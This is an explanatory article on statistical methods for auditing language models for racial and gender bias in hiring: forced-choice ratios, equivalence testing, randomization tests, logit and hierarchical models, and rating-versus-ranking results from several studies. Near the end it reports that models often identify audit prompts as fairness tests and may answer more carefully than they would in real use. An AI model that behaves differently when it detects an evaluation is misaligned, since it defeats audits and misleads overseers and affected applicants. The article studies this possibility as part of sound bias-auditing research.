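The disagreement arises because the four-fifths rule uses only the observed ratio, while the test also uses the number of trials. In small audits, chance alone often produces a failing ratio. With four groups and 200 trials, a model that selects equally will have a ratio below 0.8 about two-thirds of the time. Reducing that to 5% of the time takes roughly 1,100 trials. For a 200-trial audit, a confidence interval for the ratio is therefore much more useful than a pass or fail.

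### A forced-choice share is not a selection rate

An employer's selection rate for a group is the number of people hired from that group divided by the number who applied. In a forced-choice audit with one candidate per group, the ratio of two groups' shares of the selections is calculated in the same way as a ratio of selection rates, but it describes an artificial contest with exactly one winner.

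A forced choice can turn a tiny preference into an extreme ratio. Suppose a model scores the White candidate 81 out of 100 and three other candidates 80 each. If it always chooses the highest score, the White candidate wins every trial and the ratio is zero. If an employer used the same scores to interview everyone above 75, all four would get interviews and the ratio would be 1. The one-point gap would still affect the outcome if the employer had a single vacancy or set the cut-off at 80.5.

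Forced-choice tasks and tasks that judge profiles one at a time can give very different results. In forced choices across all 40 occupations, GPT-3.5 chose Black men's names a third as often as White men's. When it judged profiles one at a time for Gao and colleagues, it favoured White-coded names by 2.12 percentage points, a gap that fails the four-fifths rule only if the higher rate is below 10.6%. The comparison is loose, but it is a good reason not to use a forced-choice ratio to predict an employer's hiring rates.

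### Testing for near-equality

A test with 200 trials often misses a modest preference, so a non-significant result doesn't show that a model selects groups equally. For GPT-3.5's male poets, the upper limit for w is 0.14, which is consistent with the model choosing one group 31% of the time.

To support a claim of near-equality, the auditor can use an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that at least one group's share differs from 1/k by a stated margin or more, and the auditor needs enough evidence to reject it. Vohra and Ravikiran included equivalence tests in their audit.

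Qwen's choices between men and women for software developer, in the disability study, show the steps. The chi-square statistic was 0.106 (p = 0.745), which means that one gender received about 50.4% of some 1,600 choices. With a margin of five percentage points:

1. Test whether the true share could be 55% or more. Here z = (0.504 − 0.55)/√(0.55 × 0.45/1,600) = −3.69, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0001.
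2. Test whether it could be 45% or less. Here z = +4.35, with a p-value below 0.00001.
3. Take the larger p-value. If it is below 0.05, conclude that the share lies between 45% and 55%.

Nearly the same answer comes from checking whether the 90% confidence interval, here 48.4% to 52.5%, lies entirely within the margin.

With more than two groups, the auditor repeats the steps for every group and claims near-equality only if all of them pass. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because one failure is enough to block the claim. Applying a five-point margin to four occupations produces every combination of results:

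| Choices | Trials | Highest share | Chi-square p | Equivalence p | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poet, GPT-3.5, race | 200 | 28.0% | 0.78 | 0.27 | Neither a difference nor near-equality established |
| Software developer, Qwen, gender | 1,600 | 50.4% | 0.745 | 0.0001 | Within five points of equal |
| Forest technician, Qwen, gender | 1,600 | 52.6% | 0.036 | 0.028 | Unequal, but within five points |
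| Police officer, GPT-3.5, race | 200 | 72.0% | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | above 0.99 | Unequal; near-equality not established |

Neither study fixed a margin in advance, so these figures only illustrate the method. An auditor who chooses the margin after seeing the data can make almost any result pass by widening it. The margin should be based on how much inequality would matter. To guarantee that the smallest share is at least 0.8 times the largest, every share must lie within 1/(9k) of the baseline, which is 5.6 points for two groups and 2.8 points for four. A five-point margin with four groups would still allow shares of 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67.

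Narrower margins require more trials. With four groups and a five-point margin, an audit needs about 1,000 trials for a model that selects exactly equally to have an 80% chance of passing. With a 2.8-point margin, it needs more than 3,000.

Dependence between trials is especially dangerous in equivalence testing because it makes the evidence for near-equality look stronger than it is. If the Qwen experiment had a design effect of 4, its 1,600 choices would carry as much information as 400 independent ones. The result for software developers would still pass the five-point test (p = 0.03), but the p-value for forest technicians would rise to 0.17.

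## Which analysis can handle names, positions and occupations together?

Each correction described so far handles only one complication, and the correction for names assumed a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between names.

Other analyses can handle several complications together and estimate their size from the data. A randomization test accounts for differences between names when calculating the p-value. A conditional logit model estimates preferences for groups and positions together, and a hierarchical model estimates how much preferences vary between occupations. All three need the full list and the choice from every trial.

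### A randomization test that relabels whole names

If group doesn't affect the model's choices, the group labels on the names are arbitrary, and reassigning them would produce equally large statistics. A randomization test shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data are at least as uneven as the real data.

Each name must keep the same label throughout a shuffle. If "Luke" could count as White in one trial and Asian in the next, the test would treat every trial as independent. When the label stays with the name, a few names that are chosen unusually often can make the shuffled statistics large too, so the real statistic has to be larger to be significant.

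The shuffled lists must also still contain one name per group, which takes some planning:

1. Before the audit, divide the 160 names into 40 fixed sets, each with one name from each group. Put names of similar length and frequency together.
2. Run five trials with each set, in a new random order each time, and calculate the chi-square statistic from the 200 choices.
3. Within each set, shuffle the four group labels among the four names. Keep the model's choices as they are, and use the new labels for all five trials.
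4. Count the choices by group again and recalculate the statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times. If b shuffled statistics are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/10,001.

If the model always picks the same name from a set, whatever the order, the 200 choices amount to 40 decisions. The shuffled statistics then average 15 instead of 3, and the 5% threshold rises from 7.8 to about 39. A statistic of 8.76, such as that for GPT-3.5's male social workers, would not be significant, while the 248 for police officers would remain highly significant. The shuffles reproduce the variation between names, so the auditor doesn't have to assume how large it is.

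Morla and colleagues prove, without assuming a normal distribution, that a test of this type gives false alarms at no more than the stated rate, provided the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. However, they shuffle labels separately within each profile. If an audit uses the same name on several profiles, that method can give the name a different label on each, so one odd name may be enough to cause a rejection. They also warn that the statistic must depend on the labels. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the gap between a profile's highest and lowest scores, so a test based on that gap always gives p = 1.

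The choice of what to relabel can change the result. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024), older models wrote acceptance or rejection emails to applicants with 300 different first names, 50 per group. Llama2-13b accepted 32.55% of applicants overall, 33.05% of Black women and 30.38% of Hispanic men. With 756,000 emails, chance variation between emails moves a group's rate by about 0.12 points. If names within a group differ in their true acceptance rates by a standard deviation of 3 points, the selection of names moves it by about 0.4 points. The Hispanic men's 2.17-point shortfall would still be clear, but the Black women's half-point lead would not.

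An audit with one name per group can't give a significant result on this test, because every shuffle gives the same statistic and the p-value is always 1. With two sets of names, the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 0.042.

Nghiem and colleagues redrew the names for every trial, so shuffling the labels on their data would put two "White" names in some lists. This never happens under the real labels, and it would make the shuffled statistics too small. With the variation between names assumed earlier, the test would give false alarms about 12% of the time, which is lower than the ordinary test's 35% but still well above 5%. A valid alternative is to repeat the audit 99 times, each time splitting the 160 names at random into four artificial groups of 40. The p-value is then the real statistic's rank among the 100. This requires 19,800 extra model calls per occupation.

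To test many occupations, the auditor can use the same sets of names for all of them, apply each shuffle to every occupation, and record the largest statistic from each shuffle. An occupation is significant if its real statistic exceeds 95% of those maxima. This accounts for both the number of tests and the names they share.

The test gives a p-value but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. In *Bias in the Tails*, a label-shuffling test found significant differences between groups in sentence length in résumé summaries, but the differences were below 0.71 tokens.

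### Conditional logit

A conditional logit model gives each listed candidate a score and turns the scores into probabilities. For a list of k candidates, the probability that the model chooses candidate i is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V_k)],

where Vᵢ = β for the candidate's group + γ for the candidate's position + u for the candidate's name.

The auditor sets β to zero for one reference group and γ to zero for one reference position, since only differences between scores matter. Software then finds the values that make the observed choices most probable. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) used a model of this form, without the name term, to study how five language models choose between software tools with similar functions. They varied one part of a tool's description at a time and estimated its effect alongside that of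 list position.

Suppose β is 0.7 for White names and 0 for the other three groups. Since e^0.7 is 2.01, the model is about twice as likely to choose the White candidate as any one rival in a comparable position. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) converts coefficients to percentage changes in the odds with (e^β − 1) × 100%, which gives 101% here. The White candidate's share of the choices rises much less, from 25% to 40%.

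The next table adds a preference for the first position.

| White candidate's selection share | γ for first place = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 40% | 53% | 83% |
| Listed elsewhere | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Average over shuffled lists | 40% | 40% | 34% |

The preference for White names is the same in every column, but a strong position effect lowers the average share to 34%. A chi-square test uses only that average, while the logit can recover the 0.7.

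Estimating position and demographic effects together also puts them on the same scale. Vohra and Ravikiran had five current models rank four applications at a time. In a joint regression, being listed first raised an application's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The confidence interval for the difference included zero, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

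A logit with only group terms adds almost nothing to the chi-square test. The coefficient for White over Asian police officers is the logarithm of the ratio of their counts, ln(144/6) = 3.18. For social workers, the likelihood-ratio test that all group coefficients are zero gives 9.62 (p ≈ 0.02), close to the chi-square statistic of 8.76.

### Random effects for names

An auditor can't give all 160 names their own free coefficients and still estimate the group effects. Each name belongs to only one group, so the name coefficients would absorb the group differences. Random effects avoid this by treating the u values as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so the model estimates one standard deviation, σ, instead of 160 unrelated coefficients. The uncertainty in each group effect then reflects how many names the group has and how much the names differ.

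If σ is 1 and the other three names are average, the model picks a name one standard deviation above its group's average from 48% of four-name lists, instead of 25%. It picks a name one standard deviation below average from 11%. This is roughly the 20-point variation assumed in earlier examples.

Some evidence suggests much less variation between names. In an experiment with human employers, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) found that the race and sex associated with 76 first names explained nearly all the differences in how often employers contacted applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate of the variation between names was also close to zero. But both studies used full applications, in which the name is a small part of the text. A model given only a list of names has little other information, so each type of audit needs its own estimate.

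### When the other candidates on the list matter

In a conditional logit, the ratio of two candidates' probabilities is exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), which doesn't depend on who else is on the list, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. When choosing a police officer from four-name lists, GPT-3.5 picked the White name 144 times and the Black name 39 times. If this property holds, and ignoring the effects of individual names and list positions, it would pick the White name 144/183 = 79% of the time from a list with one name from each of those two groups.

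Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke the assumption. In one of their prompts, a hospital is hiring a nurse:

- Candidate A has three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care.
- Candidate B has six years in clinical decision-making and three in patient care.
- Candidate C has two years in clinical decision-making and five in patient care, so C is worse than A on both counts.

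The researchers compared choices between A and B with choices among A, B and C, averaging over every order of the candidates. Under a logit model, adding C can only take choices away from A and B, in proportion to their shares. Instead, adding C, the inferior candidate, made the models choose A more often in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in all but mechanical engineer for GPT-4. A warning in the prompt about this effect did not reliably remove it.

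Including the inferior candidate made GPT-3.5 choose the similar, better one more often only when both had the same gender. If an audit's lists varied in their mix of men and women, an effect of the mix could therefore look like a preference for one gender.

These are older models, and lists of bare names include no qualifications on which one candidate could beat another. The assumption also matters little when every list contains one name from each group, because the group coefficients then only have to describe that one kind of list. It matters when an auditor combines lists of different sizes or predicts choices from lists the audit didn't use. An auditor can check it directly by running some two-name lists and comparing the results with predictions like the 79% above.

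### Letting the preference vary by occupation

A hierarchical model gives each occupation its own group effect, but assumes that these effects come from a common distribution, whose average and spread it estimates from all the data. It is a compromise between testing each occupation separately, which ignores any information the others contain about it, and pooling the counts, which treats all occupations as alike.

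The result is shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average. In a simple version, the estimate for an occupation is

average share + w × (occupation's own share − average share), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of true shares between occupations, and s is the standard error of the occupation's own share. Suppose that the average White share is 30% and τ is 5 percentage points. Two invented occupations both have a White share of 45%:

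| Occupation | White choices | Own share (95% interval) | w | Hierarchical estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazier | 18 of 40 | 45% (31% to 60%) | 0.32 | 35% (27% to 43%) |
| Surveyor | 450 of 1,000 | 45% (42% to 48%) | 0.92 | 44% (41% to 47%) |

With only 40 trials, the glaziers' 45% could easily be due to chance, so their estimate moves two-thirds of the way to the average, while the surveyors' estimate barely moves.

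Shrinkage would also make little difference to the 40-occupation audit, because the occupations differed far more than they would by chance. A hierarchical model would move each occupation's shares toward the average by only about 7% of the distance for GPT-3.5 and 5% for Llama 3. The White share for police officers would fall from 72% to about 70%.

A full hierarchical logit models names, positions and occupations together and gives the average preference, its spread, and an interval for each occupation. A simpler option is to estimate the preference in each occupation separately and combine the results with a random-effects meta-analysis. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* uses this kind of meta-analysis to combine estimates from different language models.

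### Recommendations from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute

Two government bodies have recommended models of this kind for AI evaluations in general. Their publications don't cover forced-choice audits of discrimination, but the statistical problems are similar.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3). The report distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on all similar questions. An auditor similarly has to choose whether to draw a conclusion about 160 particular names or about names in general.

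NIST researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, which include regressions with random effects. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the two approaches gave similar estimates of general accuracy, and the mixed models gave narrower intervals when their assumptions fitted the data. The agency presents mixed models as an additional tool and says that no single formula suits every evaluation.

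Mixed models can also show where variation comes from. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On the first task, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On the second, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. An auditor could use the same breakdown to decide whether to add names or repeats.

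The UK AI Security Institute recommends hierarchical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version, which combines the data with a prior, a stated assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains. In an audit with unequal numbers of trials per occupation, a plain average would similarly give more weight to the occupations with more trials.

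Another example comes from a benchmark of 165 multi-step tasks, which models attempted repeatedly, much as an audit might repeat its lists. Models usually either passed all their attempts at a task or failed them all. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these data better than an ordinary binomial model.

Luettgau and colleagues say that hierarchical models need no correction for multiple comparisons. Shrinkage reduces the extreme estimates that cause many false alarms, but unlike Holm's procedure, it doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. Their rule for declaring two results equivalent is also too lenient. It requires only that one interval lie entirely inside the other, which can happen just because one result rests on very few trials. An equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance is safer.

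### What can go wrong with the larger models

A hierarchical model requires more decisions than a chi-square test, and some of them affect the answer. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior implied that domains would typically differ by no more than about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but their actual accuracies differed by about 1.8. The data outweighed that prior because there were thousands of questions, but 40 trials might not be enough to do so. The glaziers' estimate would fall from 35% to 31% if τ were 2 points, which is about what 0.1 implies, and rise to 40% if τ were 10 points. The auditor should choose the prior before seeing the results and report how much the results change under other reasonable priors.

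Models that estimate logits also work poorly when the language model nearly always chooses one group. If it chooses White names in all 200 trials, the best-fitting coefficient is infinite. Li and colleagues encountered this when two language models chose the same version of a tool's settings in every trial. A third almost always chose one version, but the confidence interval for its coefficient of 16.23 included zero. An auditor who looked only at significance would have missed one of the strongest effects in the study.

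Firth's penalized estimation keeps coefficients finite even when a model always chooses the same group. With two groups and no other terms, it is equivalent to adding 0.5 to each count, so a 200–0 result gives a coefficient of ln(200.5/0.5) = 5.99. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) used the method when GPT chose a PhD candidate in all but one decision, and treats the coefficient as a sign of a near-uniform preference, not a precise measurement. The raw counts are usually clearer when choices are this one-sided.

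Too few names can cause a less obvious failure. Vohra and Ravikiran had five names for each combination of race and gender. When they quadrupled the data in one experiment, the interval from their hierarchical model became five times as wide. The model attributed much of the variation to names, which overlap completely with race. It also failed to converge in some analyses, meaning the software didn't settle on a stable answer. They switched to a simpler regression with errors clustered by list, which gave consistent intervals but didn't solve the shortage of names.

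### When the chi-square test is enough

The plain chi-square test is enough when the auditor draws a new list for every trial, includes one name from each group, shuffles the order, and limits the conclusion to the names in the pool. An analysis that leaves out position then loses some power but doesn't cause false positives.

The chi-square test is also enough when the imbalance is too large for any plausible correction to matter, as in GPT-3.5's results for police officers. Allowing for names can't make a nonsignificant result significant, such as the one for poets, because it only adds uncertainty. The larger statistical models are most useful for intermediate results, conclusions about names in general, and estimates of how a preference varies between occupations.

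## Does a significant result show that the model is biased?

A significant chi-square test is evidence that a model's true selection shares differ from 1/k. Calling that difference discrimination takes several more steps, each based on a premise the test doesn't check. The table lists these steps for male police officers in the audit by Nghiem and colleagues, where GPT-3.5 chose White names 72% of the time and Asian names 3%.

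| Conclusion | Premise it needs | GPT-3.5, male police officers |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the groups unequally | A valid baseline of 1/k | Sound: one name per group, in random order |
| It does so because of group | Quirks of particular names don't explain the pattern | Likely: the same names gave a very different result for translators, but the audit had no placebo comparison |
| The preference is large enough to matter | A standard for what counts as large | Met by almost any standard for shares |
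| The preference is unfair | Equal candidates should have equal chances | Plausible: the prompt described the candidates as similar |
| The model would discriminate in use | Behaviour in the audit carries over to real hiring | Untested: the prompt contained no résumés |

Even a model that prefers every name in a group may not be responding to race itself. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) that names also convey education, income and citizenship. Applicants who lose out have little reason to care which of these the model responds to, but the distinction matters more for predicting what it would do if an application revealed race in some other way.

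Other signals of group membership are harder to interpret, because some could be relevant to the job. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from résumés and signalled ethnicity and gender through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One of their male markers was belonging to a robotics club, which a recruiter might reasonably take as a sign of technical interest. To check, they also compared résumés that differed only in the stated language, for jobs with no language requirement. All four models they tested still selected the version associated with Chinese applicants most often.

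Whether unequal selection is unfair is a moral question that more data can't settle. Gao and colleagues think models should favor neither group, so they object both to GPT-3.5's preference for White-coded names and to some later models' preference for Black-coded names. Someone who thinks employers should give underrepresented groups an advantage could accept the same results and judge the later models differently. Keita and colleagues treat equal outputs as a baseline for measurement, "not a ruling that every difference is unfair".

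### Why make the model choose?

If the candidates in a forced choice differ only in group, no qualification can explain or justify choosing one group more often, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate who deserved the job.

Comparison can also reveal preferences that ratings miss. When rating two similar CVs from 1 to 10, a model may round both to 8 even if it slightly prefers one. Rozado used pairs of CVs for this reason. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that GPT-4 was less likely to make biased decisions when it did not have to compare people, although some bias remained.

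Hiring often ends in a forced choice. Rozado notes that employers usually narrow the field to a few similarly qualified finalists, and a slight preference could then decide who gets the job.

### How a forced choice magnifies a small preference

The same sensitivity is the main objection to the method. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the standard version, which divides each score by the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides by the total. With two candidates whose names are one token each, and no other possible answers, this simplifies to

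P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where d is A's score minus B's score and T is the temperature. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the name with the higher score.

| Score gap d | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.02 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 62.2% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 73.1% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 100% |

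With a score gap of 0.1 in favor of A, an audit of 200 trials at temperature 1 would reject equal selection only about 11% of the time. At temperature 0, the same scores would lead the model to choose A in all 200 trials, and the chi-square statistic would be 200, its maximum for two groups.

In a real audit, the names and their order change between trials, so the gap between the candidates' scores changes too. Suppose A's group adds 0.1 to A's score, and all other differences between the candidates add a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. At temperature 0, A wins whenever the total is positive. That happens in 98% of trials if s is 0.05, 69% if s is 0.2, and 54% if s is 1.

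A selection share measures the strength of the model's preference for a group relative to all the other differences between candidates. When a list gives only names, little besides the group separates the candidates, so even a weak preference can produce extreme shares. Real applicants also differ in experience, training and many other respects, so the same preference would change fewer outcomes.

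The skew would still matter to applicants if an employer used a model this way. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that asking a model to choose one of several candidates arguably increases the risk of preferential treatment, and advise against it.

The difference in qualifications needed to offset a preference is a better guide to its strength. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* used generated profiles with quantified qualifications to separate the weight a model gives to qualifications from the weight it gives to demographics, which a list of four names does not allow. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones.

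### What happens when the model may decline to choose

If forcing a choice creates the preference, a neutral option should remove it. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found this effect when GPT-4o valued the lives of people from different countries. The model favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but consistently valued them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

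Many models often choose a neutral option when they have one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models which of two values they preferred and also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found contrary evidence when it added a "skip" option to questions from several tests of social bias. Models used the option, but it rarely shifted their preferences by more than five percentage points. When a model gave a definite answer, its preferences closely matched those in the forced-choice version.

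These findings are compatible. Suppose a model splits 70 to 30 between two groups when it has to choose. Given a neutral option, it might take that option in 90 of 100 trials and split the other ten 7 to 3. Its preference among definite answers hasn't changed, but that preference now affects a tenth as many decisions. An auditor who offers a neutral option should therefore report both how often the model takes it and how the remaining answers split. None of the three studies tested hiring choices, so they don't show how often current models would decline to choose between equal applicants.

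### Choosing and rating the same CVs

The models Rozado tested chose the woman in 56.9% of valid choices. When they rated the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's average rating was only 0.09 standard deviations higher, a difference Rozado calls negligible.

The two results are closer than they look. Both formats favoured women. If ratings with that average difference decided each contest, and the differences followed a normal distribution, women would win about 53% or 54% of the time. Their lead in the forced choice was roughly two or three times as large.

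(Rozado also reports that no single model's rating gap was significant after correction. That is hard to reconcile with the pooled result, a t statistic of 16.14. With 22 models, at least one would need a t of 3.4 or more, which is enough to survive the correction, unless the separate tests used averages instead of individual pairs.)

Tan and colleagues found similar gaps between groups whether models compared résumés or scored them. The 18 models they tested compared each marked résumé with an unmarked copy, with ties allowed, and separately scored every résumé from 1 to 100. The researchers measured each group's win rate in the comparisons and, for the scores, the share of jobs in which the group reached the top score. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the comparisons and 6.3 in the scores. In both formats, résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers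 generally did best, and those with Indian and Malay markers did worst.

That is some evidence against the idea that comparison always magnifies a preference. But the scoring measure may magnify small preferences too, because it counts only whether a résumé reaches the top score, and losing a single point can keep it from doing so. The paper describes its results as a controlled test of robustness, not an estimate of real-world discrimination.

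### Choosing candidates and setting their pay

Nghiem and colleagues also had the models recommend a salary for one candidate at a time. They took 20 real biographies for each of 28 occupations, removed the signs of gender, and inserted each of the 320 names. The table compares GPT-3.5's salary offers with its forced choices across the 40 hiring occupations.

| GPT-3.5, men's names | Share of forced choices | Occupations with higher pay than White men | Occupations with lower pay |
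|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45.9% | – | – |
| Black | 15.3% | 16 | 1 |
| Hispanic | 14.2% | 7 | 5 |
| Asian | 24.6% | 3 | 7 |

The model seldom chose Black men but offered them more than White men in 16 of the 28 occupations. White women, by contrast, were the most frequent choice in 28 of 40 occupations when men and women were on the same list, yet GPT-3.5 offered them less than White men in 19 occupations and more in none. When a group was offered more than White men, the gap was usually less than about 2%.

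A forced choice can magnify a preference, but that can't explain a reversal like this, because in the two-option formula the candidate with the higher score stays ahead at every temperature.

One likely reason is that the hiring prompt listed only names, while these salary prompts also included a biography. When the researchers asked for salaries without biographies, GPT-3.5 offered White men the most in all nine occupations where the groups differed significantly. The model therefore favoured White men in both tasks when the prompts gave only names. The advantage for Black men appeared when the salary prompts included a biography, and a forced choice between full biographies might have shown it as well.

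### A gender gap in salary estimates

Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, covering men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. All versions of a résumé had the same employment record and qualifications. For each candidate, five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Each model did so once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training.

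The average salary estimate was between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role. For scale, the paper cites the 5% gap at which EU pay transparency rules can require an employer to carry out a joint pay assessment, though that rule doesn't apply to model outputs.

The versions differed in wording as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in men's résumés and "empathetic" in women's. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied names and wording separately. The results for the regular recruiter are below, as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions.

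| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For the senior HR expert, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate significantly only in Llama. The wording of the résumés raised it in every model and for both roles. The consistent gap in the main study therefore comes partly from how the résumés described people. An employer could regard those descriptions as relevant, even though the researchers assigned them by gender.

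Separating the two parts also helps explain an apparent conflict. All the models in Rozado's study, including GPT-4o-mini, chose women more often, but GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates in the main study favoured men. That salary advantage disappears when the wording is identical. DeepSeek's estimates still favour men with identical wording, although its models also chose women more often in Rozado's study. A model can apparently choose women more often for a job and still estimate lower salaries for them, as a person who knows about the pay gap might.

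The job recommendations show why an auditor needs to measure how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The male and female versions of a résumé received quite different lists of job titles. But when the researchers sent GPT-4o-mini the same prompt twice for each of eight résumés, the two lists differed about as much as the male and female lists.

Keita and colleagues call their results evidence of sensitivity to the combined cues, not proof of hiring discrimination. The prompts included no vacancy or employer, and nobody was hired.

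### Does ranking reverse the result of rating?

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested the same models on the same subject in two formats. Fourteen models assessed requests for help with rent, medical bills or education from claimants whose names signalled one of four racial groups and one of two genders. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants had smaller advantages. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions behind White claimants, while Black claimants were neither ahead of nor behind them.

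In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. When the requests differed only in the names, the median model always split the money equally. When the requests also described different situations, it did so in only 2% of the sets that varied race. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, compared with an equal share of $2,500 among four claimants.

Lukk concludes that audits with identical candidates understate bias. That may be so, but some of the increase in sets with different situations could be noise. These sets leave more room for random variation, which can't cancel out because the measure averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction. The cause of a claimant's hardship mattered much more than race. People in need through no fault of their own received $469 more than those who had caused the problem themselves.

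Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 profiles per field with 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time with ties allowed. In the main ranking test, the four applications differed in quality, and each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

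None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The hiring results for Black and White applicants were:

| Task | Black minus White | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Shortlisting | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking, 150 sets per model | +0.022 positions | −0.090 to +0.134 |
| Ranking, 750 sets per model | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

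The rating advantage is in the same direction as Lukk's and about half as large. The researchers disclose that they added 600 sets to the ranking test after seeing the first estimate. An equivalence test on the larger sample limits any difference to 0.052 positions in either direction, below the 0.067 that Lukk found. The advantage of being listed first was 0.11 positions, at least comparable with any demographic effect.

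They also tested whether their analysis could detect a disparity by planting known differences in the triage rankings. It estimated planted differences of 0.50 and 0.25 standard deviations as 0.48 and 0.19. It could not reliably distinguish planted differences of 0.10 or less from zero, and the effects in dispute are about that small. Rerunning Lukk's requests on the five models gave estimates in the same direction as the originals, but their intervals included zero.

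A baseline can easily fail, as it did in one of their side experiments. Reworded instructions seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 standard deviations for Black applicants, but this was because a flaw in the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the penalty fell to 0.01.

### What the ranking study leaves open

The strongest ranking result covers only Black and White applicants in hiring, whereas Lukk's ranking penalty was for Asian claimants. In lending and triage, the smallest differences the rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067.

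The study's main rankings also mixed stronger and weaker applications, and the models were not forced to rank equal candidates. A slight preference for a group won't move a weak application above a strong one, but it could decide every choice between equals. The null result is therefore evidence against a substantial racial preference in these models' rankings, but it doesn't show what they would do if told to pick one name from a list of four.

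When the four applications differed only in the names, the models tied them every time. They also tied them when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties weren't specific to race. One explanation is that equal treatment is the right answer when nothing relevant differs. Consistent with this, Lukk's models rarely split the money equally when the requests differed in the cause of need.

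Another explanation is that the models recognize a test and answer accordingly. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They gave the same answer equally often for the sets that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the data can't separate the two explanations. For rankings of applications that differed in quality, the figure was 2%. (A multiple-choice version of the question gave 70%, but it also gave 74% for sets with no demographic contrast, probably because it suggested the answer.)

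A list with one name from each racial group is very easy to recognize as a test, so a current model might choose more carefully in a forced-choice audit than it would in a company's hiring software.

### Do short tests predict behaviour in realistic use?

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) compared a short test of associations between gender and occupation with more realistic tasks. The short test measured whether a model was more likely to continue a phrase such as "accountant is" with a male or a female word. In the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of typical users, and exercises for people learning English. The researchers scored each of these tasks in three ways and checked whether the short test ranked the models in the same order.

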